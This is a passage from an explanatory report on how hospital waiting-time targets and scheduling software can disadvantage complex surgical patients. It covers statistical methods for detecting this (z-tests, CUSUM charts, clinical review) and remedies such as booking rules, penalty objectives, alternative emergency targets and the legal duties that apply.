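Suppose similar hospitals without the scheduler together have 600 complex patients a year, and the share they treat in time falls from 56% to 50%. The estimated effect of the scheduler is −15 − (−6) = −9 percentage points. The analyst again divides the estimate by the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/n, now over the four groups, and gets a z of about 1.6. There is still strong evidence that complex patients at the first hospital did worse, but only weak evidence that the scheduler was responsible. This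 z overstates the evidence if hospitals' results tend to vary from year to year, because the formula accounts only for chance differences between patients.

An analysis co-written by Windmeijer (2007) used this kind of comparison, between England and Scotland, to estimate the effect of England's waiting-time targets. Cooper and colleagues used the same method and found that NHS hospitals near private treatment centres were left with sicker patients. The method is therefore one of the few tests with some record of detecting selection by complexity.

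The comparison is misleading if the hospitals' trends already differed. An interrupted time series deals with this by fitting the trend before a change and looking for a break afterwards. Kirkwood (2022) used one to compare the most and least deprived patients having hip and knee surgery in Scotland between 1997 and 2019. It looked for breaks in 2002, when a waiting-time programme began, and in 2010, when austerity began. An analyst could compare patients by complexity instead of deprivation and look for a break when the tool went live.

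The analyst should also check whether the lists were of similar length. *Cumulative incidence for wait-list death in relation to length of queue* found that heart patients who joined a list that would take more than a month to clear had a 60% higher weekly death rate after adjustment. A longer list can therefore make outcomes worse even if nobody changes the order of treatment.

### Control charts

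A control chart tracks a figure over time and raises an alarm when it crosses a set limit. One common type, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, can pick up a run of small shortfalls that would look harmless month by month:

New total = old total + (expected − actual) − k, or zero if this is negative

The hospital receives about 17 complex referrals a month and, at a rate of 55%, should treat about nine of them in time. Suppose the allowance for normal variation, k, is 1 and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 6.

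| Month of referral | Expected in time | Actual | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 7 | 7 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in month five of the chart, but the hospital has to wait another 18 weeks for the results of that month's referrals, so it would find out about nine months after the tool went live. A chart of how often patients are passed over would be quicker, because the hospital has that count as soon as it has booked each session.

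A lower limit gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. The analyst can choose a limit by simulating several years in which nothing changes and counting the false alarms. Charting many groups at once also creates false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 64%. The hospital should choose a few groups before the tool starts, or set a higher limit for each.

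*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) uses a similar chart, a CUSUM chart, to track a clinical model's performance in under-represented groups, and tests the chart on simulated changes in the patients.

In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) explain that a model's predictions can look wrong because staff acted on them. For example, if a model predicts that certain patients will soon be back in hospital, doctors may arrange follow-up appointments that keep them well. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) proposes a CUSUM method that controls the rate of false alarms even if the model or the way clinicians use it changes.

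A scheduler can create the opposite problem. If it predicts that Mr K's operation will be cancelled and therefore never books him, nobody will find out whether the prediction was right. The hospital should chart whether complex patients get treatment, as well as the model's accuracy. Feng and colleagues compared six monitoring procedures, but only in simulations, so it is unclear how well such charts would work with a hospital's incomplete records.

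### Clinical review of removed patients

The only way to know whether removed patients still needed care is to look at their notes and, if necessary, contact them. In the worked example, a clinician could review all 30. Suppose 18 still needed treatment and 12 were duplicates or had recovered. Leaving out only those 12 gives 80 treated in time out of 188, or 43%, and a z of 2.5, which triggers the alarm again. For a fair comparison, the clinician should review the previous year's removals in the same way.

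A larger hospital will need to take a random sample. If it removed 300 complex patients and a review of 60 finds that nine still needed treatment, the estimate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 26%, or 24 to 78 of the 300. Even if the reviewer finds none who still needed treatment among the 60, the true rate could be as high as 5%. The sample should include simple patients for comparison, and the reviewer should not know which removals came after the tool was introduced.

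The hospital can sort removals by recorded reason and sample from each group. In the national coding scheme published by AIHW, the Australian government's health statistics agency, "could not be contacted" includes patients who died while waiting, so reviewers should check that group against death records first.

A high number of removals does not by itself show exclusion. *The problem of waiting lines for otorhinolaryngology surgeries in public services* describes a 1990 English study in which validation removed 3,531 of the 8,004 patients on a list, or 44%.

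No published review of this kind appears to have compared simple and complex patients. The closest example is the Phoenix inspection, which found waiting veterans who were not on the official list. A sample drawn only from removed patients would miss people like them.

### How many patients a small specialty needs

The worked example had 200 complex patients each year. A small specialty may have only 60. To have an 80% chance of detecting a given fall with the z-test, the analyst needs this many complex patients in each period:

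n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. For a fall from 55% to 40%:

n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.24) ÷ 0.0225 = 170

The specialty would need almost three years of patients from before the tool was introduced and three years from after. Detecting a fall from 55% to 50% would take about 1,560 patients, or 26 years' worth, in each period.

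With 60 patients in each period, the test would detect the 15-point fall only about 38% of the time. Using three years of earlier records instead of one raises this to about 53%, provided nothing else changed in those years. A result of "no significant difference" from a small specialty is therefore weak evidence that complex patients are not being excluded.

The hospital could combine data from several specialties that use the same tool, although the average might then hide a problem in one of them. It could also treat a weaker signal, such as a z of 1.3, as a reason to look further. With 60 complex patients a year, a clinician can read the notes of everyone who was not treated in time, which is probably a better use of effort than a more elaborate statistical test.

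### False alarms

Complex patients often have good reasons to wait. Mr K may need treatment for his angina before a surgeon can safely operate on his hip, or he may ask to wait until his daughter can look after him. Queensland Health's *Planned surgery performance* (2024) records patients as "not ready" if they are not clinically ready or choose not to go ahead. Without this information, an analyst could mistake these delays for exclusion. Sobolev and colleagues limited their analysis to the first 52 weeks because they could not identify periods when patients were not ready.

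The analyst can repeat the z-test using only patients who were ready. Suppose 40 of the 200 complex patients in the first year were not ready at any point within 18 weeks. The table shows two possibilities for the second year.

| | Before | After, if 45 were not ready | After, if 75 were not ready |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complex patients who were ready | 160 | 155 | 125 |
| Treated in time | 110 (69%) | 80 (52%) | 80 (64%) |
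| z compared with before | – | 3.1 | 0.8 |

If 45 patients were not ready, deferral cannot explain the fall. If 75 were not ready, deferral explains most of the fall, but the hospital still has to account for the increase from 40. More patients may have been too ill for surgery, or staff may have started using "not ready" for patients who were hard to book, or taken longer to arrange heart tests.

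The dates can help distinguish these explanations. If Mr K asked for a delay before the scheduler first left him out, he probably wasn't excluded. If staff marked him as not ready only after the scheduler passed over him six times, the analyst should ask why. It also helps to know who requested the delay, whether the notes give a clinical reason, and whether anyone booked the test or treatment he needed.

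Differences between procedures can also cause false alarms. *Impact of delayed elective urological surgery* examined 488 patients at one hospital department and found that 51% had had their operation postponed at least once. The figure was 73% for one common prostate operation and lower for cancer surgery, as clinical priority would suggest. If most complex patients at a hospital were waiting for benign prostate surgery, they would appear to be disadvantaged by their complexity even if staff ignored it. The analyst should therefore compare patients who need the same procedure with the same urgency. The study included only people who eventually came in for surgery, so it would have missed anyone whose operation was postponed until they left the list.

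An official reason for treating patients out of turn is not always a good one. Guidance from NSW Health, in New South Wales, Australia, ranks patients by the number of days they were ready for care, which is a sensible way to avoid false alarms. But it lets hospitals treat patients out of that order to make full use of theatre time. Repeatedly choosing short operations to fill sessions could be justified on these grounds every week. The analyst should count patients skipped for this reason as passed over, and check whether the hospital ever gives them a session long enough for their operation.

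## Correcting the target, the objective or the booking rule

A hospital that finds complex patients are being excluded, or expects a tool it is considering to exclude them, can change its booking rules within days and at little cost. It may need the supplier's help to change a scheduler's objective, and it needs the government to change a national target.

### Booking rules

The simplest correction is to book urgent patients first and everyone else broadly in order of referral. In Findlay's made-up example, this achieved nearly the same percentage as the best target-driven schedule. A strict order would leave gaps in some sessions, so staff could fill a gap with a short operation after checking that nobody who joined the list earlier would fit.

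Staff can evade a rule that patients are booked in date order by raising the urgency of a patient they want to treat or restarting the waiting-time clock of a patient they don't want to treat. An auditor should therefore check bookings against the original referral date and look for changes of urgency shortly before a booking.

Date order won't help Mr K if other bookings have already broken up every long session. The hospital can reserve time for long cases instead. Suppose it runs ten hip sessions a week of 240 minutes each. Each session has room for three fit patients at 75 minutes each, ignoring the time between operations. Reserving 130 minutes for a complex patient in two of the sessions leaves room for only one fit patient in each of those, so the week's total falls from 30 operations to 28.

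To avoid wasting theatre time, the hospital might release a reserved slot if no complex patient is ready a week beforehand. But if it is slow to arrange these patients' heart tests, it will release the slot every week and fill it with short operations. It should report how often it releases the slot and why.

The hospital can also limit how often it passes over a patient. After three times, for example, Mr K would get the next suitable session unless someone more urgent needed it. Staff could get around the limit by marking him as not ready or offering him dates he can't manage. Marking him as not ready should require a clinical reason and should not reset the count.

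No study appears to have tested whether any of these rules protects complex patients. The rules are still worth trying first because staff can check them by hand and reverse them easily.

### A penalty that keeps growing

A scheduler that counts breaches has no reason to prefer a patient at 26 weeks to one at 19. One solution is to give it a penalty that grows with every week past the limit:

Total penalty = sum of u × (weeks past 18)² for everyone left waiting

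Here u is an urgency weight, and patients who have waited less than 18 weeks add nothing. Suppose four patients are equally urgent, each with u = 1, and 150 minutes of theatre time are left this week.

| Patient | Wait by the end of the week | Length of operation | Penalty if left waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mr K | 26 weeks | 130 minutes | 64 |
| Ms A | 20 weeks | 75 minutes | 4 |
| Mr B | 19 weeks | 75 minutes | 1 |
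| Ms C | 12 weeks | 60 minutes | 0 |

A scheduler that minimises breaches will book Ms A and Mr B, leaving only Mr K past 18 weeks. Under the new objective, that choice has a total penalty of 64, while booking Mr K alone has a penalty of 5, so the scheduler will book Mr K. The hospital then does one operation instead of two and leaves 20 minutes unused. If its list has 100 pathways, 65 of them under 18 weeks, it will report 65.7% under 18 weeks instead of 66.3%.

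Small changes to the formula can reverse the result. If the scheduler squared the whole wait instead of the weeks past 18, the penalty would be 676 for leaving Mr K and 761 for leaving the other two, so it would pass him over again. If it counted the weeks past 18 without squaring them, he would also lose his place to two patients who had each waited 23 weeks, because their combined ten weeks past the limit would exceed his eight.

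The penalty shortens Mr K's delay but does not prevent it. If two patients like Ms A and Mr B competed with him every week, he would have to wait 21 weeks before his penalty of 9 exceeded their combined 5. A hospital could also remove his penalty by sending him back to his GP and starting a new clock when he returned.

### Treating the longest wait first

A stricter objective is to make the longest wait as short as possible, then the second longest, and so on. This protects Mr K however long his operation takes, but may delay many other people.

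In *A Predictive-Prescriptive Analytics Framework for Fair Computed Tomography Scheduling and Radiologist Workload*, Ambrosi, Bortolotto and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle to follow-up CT scans at an emergency radiology department in Pavia, Italy. They used records of 26,945 examinations to build and test models that predicted how long each scan and its report would take. Their program then scheduled 15 patients over five days, with two scanners and two radiologists. It reduced the heaviest daily workload first, within limits on how far each scan could move from its recommended day.

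With the tightest workable limits on moving scans, 12 patients kept their day and three moved by one day. The busiest radiologist then averaged 576.6 minutes of reporting in a day. Looser limits cut this to 494.7 minutes and raised the lightest workload from 231.0 to 299.8 minutes. Letting scans move by one or two days achieved most of the improvement, although more flexibility helped when most patients were due on the same day.

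The experiment tested fairness mainly between radiologists, and patients gave up some of their recommended days to achieve it. Buyers of a "fair" scheduler should therefore ask whom it is fair to. Ambrosi and colleagues chose the recommended days at random, treated all patients as equally urgent and gave every patient a scan within the week, so their results can't show whether the method would stop a hospital from excluding complex patients.

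The model that predicted reporting times most accurately did not produce the best schedules, so a supplier's accuracy figures are not enough for a theatre scheduler to choose a tool. When the researchers doubled the numbers of patients, scanners and radiologists, the average computing time needed to explore the possible trade-offs rose from three minutes to 645. That may be acceptable for a weekly plan, but not for one that staff need to change during the day.

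### Limits on the gap between groups

A scheduler can also limit how much worse one group fares than another. Ambrosi and colleagues cite an earlier model for allocating MRI scans that limited how far each patient group's rejection rate could differ from the average. A similar limit for complex patients would address refusals as well as long waits.

The hospital has to choose which gap to limit. *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* shows that some gaps are much harder to measure reliably than others. In its simulated emergency department, one of the two patient groups takes longer to triage and treat, and 90% of that group need help with communication, so they resemble complex patients in some ways.

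The researchers compared 12 policies for setting priorities and using a fast stream. They scored each on how often patients met a time limit and how many gave up waiting, with a deduction for complicated rules. They then looked for the best policy that kept the gap between the groups within one of three limits:

- 13 minutes for the average wait;
- 28 minutes for the wait that 90% of patients do not exceed;
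- 38 minutes for the average of the longest 10% of waits.

The researchers set these limits so that the same policy was best under all three, with the same loss of performance. But the longest waits are rare, so estimates of them are less certain. With 5,000 simulated samples, their best method identified the right policy at least 85% of the time when they limited the gap in average waits. It did not reach 85% under either of the other limits, and the figure was about 80% for the longest 10% of waits.

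Each sample was one day's results for one group under one policy. Split equally, 5,000 samples would give about 208 days for each combination of group and policy, far more than a hospital could get from a short pilot of 12 policies. More data are also needed when a policy is close to the limit, and halving the distance to the point where the best policy changes requires about four times as much.

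The gap in average waits between complex and simple patients is the easiest measure to check, but it can miss a few complex patients who wait extremely long. A hospital could limit that gap in its scheduling tool and have a clinician review the longest waits individually. It would also need to track each group's waits separately, because making simple patients wait longer would also narrow the gap.

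A minimum share for complex patients is easier to explain. If a fifth of the people on the list are complex, the hospital could require a fifth of its operations to be for them. If operations take 130 minutes for complex patients and 75 for fit ones, the average would be 86 minutes, and the hospital would do about 13% fewer operations than if it treated only fit patients. It could still meet the rule by choosing the easiest complex patients. Reporting their operation lengths and other illnesses would help expose this.

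Changing the objective need not reduce performance much, as Samorani and colleagues found for a clinic's waiting room. Performance could fall more in surgery, because a complex patient uses more theatre time however fairly the hospital schedules patients.

### Other emergency targets

If hospitals select patients because of the target, correcting one scheduler will leave the same pressure on everyone else. The main alternatives to the four-hour percentage help complex patients in different ways, but all create new ways to improve the figure without improving care.

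| Measure | How it helps complex patients | How a hospital could game it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time in the department | Every hour counts, even after a long wait | Treat short cases first or attract more minor ones |
| 95th-centile time | More of the slow cases affect the result | Let the slowest 5% wait even longer |
| Share staying over 12 hours | Discourages extremely long waits | Move patients to another unit just before 12 hours |
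| Separate average for admitted patients | Quick discharges can't hide their delays | Admit people who could have gone home |

A hospital judged only by its average wait would still leave the longest case until last. In the earlier example of five patients and one clinician, treating the short cases first also cut the average.

When admitted patients and those who go home have separate averages, shorter stays for those who go home can't hide delays for those who need a bed. But separate averages also give hospitals a reason to move patients between the groups. Suppose admitted patients stay eight hours on average and the others three. If doctors admit someone who would otherwise have gone home after five hours, and that patient still leaves the department at five hours, both averages fall. This is a realistic risk, because Gruber and colleagues found that English hospitals have already admitted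 patients unnecessarily to avoid breaches.

Counting a 12-hour limit from arrival prevents a hospital from improving its figures by delaying the decision to admit. Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times* reports that in May 2026 about 3% of all patients attending A&E waited over 12 hours after a decision to admit them. That figure omits the time they waited before the decision.

*Performing or not performing* proposes that managers also track the share of patients who leave within two hours, because a few minutes either side of two hours are unlikely to matter much. But at one of the two departments it studied, fewer than 2% of patients were admitted within two hours in each of the seven years. A target based on this measure would reward hospitals almost entirely for patients who go home quickly, so it is a poor way to protect complex patients.

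### The trial at 14 trusts

England tested several of these ideas. In 2018 the prime minister asked Stephen Powis, the NHS's national medical director, to review its waiting-time targets. Fourteen trusts tried new measures for emergency care from May 2019 to May 2023, according to NHS England's *Impact of CRS Field Testing on A&E Timeseries* (2023).

The trusts began by testing the average time in A&E. NHS England's *Urgent and Emergency Care (UEC)* says that no safety concerns were reported in this phase, and that the trusts then tested the time to initial assessment and the treatment of critical conditions such as stroke and sepsis. NHS England's *Transformation of urgent and emergency care* (2020) proposed ten measures to replace the four-hour standard, including separate measures of the average time in A&E for admitted and for other patients, the share of patients staying over 12 hours,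 and the time between being ready to leave A&E and leaving it.

The review proposed dropping the four-hour measure completely, because managers might otherwise keep concentrating on it. This had happened before. Matthew Cooke, a former national clinical director, told the Nuffield Trust that intense management of the four-hour target had negated the wider set of indicators he introduced.

However, the review also proposed combining the new measures into a score out of ten, with one point for each measure a hospital passed. This would have brought back the problem of thresholds, since a hospital that improved on a measure but still missed the pass mark would have gained no point for it.

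NHS England's *Clinically led review of urgent and emergency care standards* (2021) reports that 67% of those who replied to the consultation supported replacing the standard and 13% opposed it. Fewer supported using an average instead of a percentage, with 54% in favour and 24% against. NHS England also considered adding a centile, partly to limit the risk to patients who stayed too long.

The evidence from the trial is mixed. NHS Providers' *Feedback on the proposed standards* says early updates showed fewer emergency admissions and fewer of the longest waits. A later HSJ analysis found that average waits for admitted patients rose by about two hours and 40 minutes at the trial trusts between the summers of 2019 and 2022, compared with just over two hours elsewhere. The trial trusts had started with shorter waits than the national average.

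The four-hour results also worsened more at the trial trusts. Before the trial, leaving these trusts out raised the national percentage by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. When they began reporting again in June 2023, including them lowered the national figure by about 0.7 points. Their four-hour result was around 68%.

It's hard to blame the new measures for this, because the pandemic affected hospitals differently and the trusts were not randomly assigned. The Nuffield Trust had earlier suggested randomised trials of such indicators. The government also had not agreed what level of performance hospitals should reach on the new measures, so the trial removed the old pressure without fully replacing it. Adrian Boyle, then RCEM's president-elect, said that the "scrutiny and managerial grip" that had accompanied the target had gone (Patient Safety Learning, 2022).

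The trial also made outside scrutiny difficult. The 14 trusts stopped reporting four-hour results so that the old target would not influence the test. Findlay (2019) questioned this decision in *Should pilot sites ‘go dark’ while testing new A&E measures?*. By March 2022, NHS England had still not published the trial data. Kirby (2022) reports in *NHS experts seek proof new A&E standards will improve patient care* that RCEM, the King's Fund and the Nuffield Trust were concerned about this. No published result appears to compare complex patients with others who had the same complaint. The figures for admitted patients come closest, and they do not support the idea that averages alone would protect complex patients.

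The decision to keep the standard was political. Replacing it needed the government's agreement, and the health secretary Sajid Javid had called it the "wrong target". But in September 2022 a successor, Thérèse Coffey, told MPs that there would be no changes to it. Banbury FM reports that she had recently waited nearly nine hours in A&E and said of the target, "I believe it matters". She does not appear to have based her decision on the trial's results.

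### Payment adjusted for case mix

Payment can also give hospitals a reason to avoid complex patients, so the health service may have to change what it pays as well. Suppose a hospital receives £6,000 for each of 100 hip replacements, of which 70 take 75 minutes of theatre time and 30 take 130. If the health service paid by expected theatre time without spending more overall, the price would be about £4,900 for a simple operation and £8,500 for a complex one. The hospital would no longer earn less per minute by treating Mr K, but a treatment centre that accepted only fit patients would lose almost a fifth of its income.

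Hospitals could record more illnesses to qualify for the higher price for complex patients. Basing the price on GP records or a fixed table of expected operation times would make this harder. The price should not depend on how long the operation actually took, because hospitals would then earn more by working slowly.

### Safety and equality duties

A hospital keeps its legal duties even if the supplier describes a scheduler as operational software. England has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for suppliers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Each requires a clinical safety officer, a hazard log and a written safety case. Both appear to cover a scheduler that affects when patients have surgery, and its hazard log should include the risk that it repeatedly passes over a patient. A triage tool that assesses individual patients' urgency may also count as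 a medical device, while a program that only fills theatre sessions probably does not.

The Equality Act 2010 applies to both kinds of tool. Age and disability are protected characteristics, though complexity is not, and many complex patients are old or disabled. A booking rule that puts them at a particular disadvantage may be unlawful indirect discrimination unless the hospital can justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The hospital must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled patients, such as phoning someone who can't answer a text.

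Public bodies have a further duty to consider how their decisions affect equality, and they cannot delegate it to a supplier. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty because the force had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier's commercial secrecy did not excuse the force. A hospital that cannot see how a scheduler works should therefore at least test its results by age and disability before using it.

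### Conditions to settle before a tool goes live

The hospital should first run the tool on about a year of past waiting lists. It can then compare the actual bookings with the plans the tool produces under the supplier's default objective and under a corrected one. It should record the number of operations, the longest waits and how often the tool passed people over, separately for complex patients and for others. Where it knows how long an operation took, it should use that time to check whether each plan would have fitted into the session.

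A simulation can't include patients who never reached the list, and it has to estimate operation lengths for people who left without surgery. It also can't predict how staff will react to the tool's suggestions. So a good simulation result is a reason to begin a monitored pilot, not to adopt the tool everywhere.

One named person should have the authority to switch the tool off. A senior clinician would be a sensible choice, provided the hospital does not judge them mainly by the headline measure. The supplier should not be able to change the objective, its weights or the prediction model without this person's written agreement, and any such change should require a new simulation.

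The hospital also needs to decide in advance when to suspend the tool. For example, it could do so if a ready patient is passed over four times without a clinical reason, or if complex patients' share of theatre time falls by a fifth for two months running. A small specialty should not wait for a statistically significant result, since that could take years. Acting sooner may mean some false alarms, but a pause to check a few patients' notes causes little disruption if staff can still book by hand.

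Staff should keep practising the manual process while the tool is in use, so that they can return to booking by urgency and date order if the hospital suspends it. They can start by reviewing the patients the tool has passed over most often.
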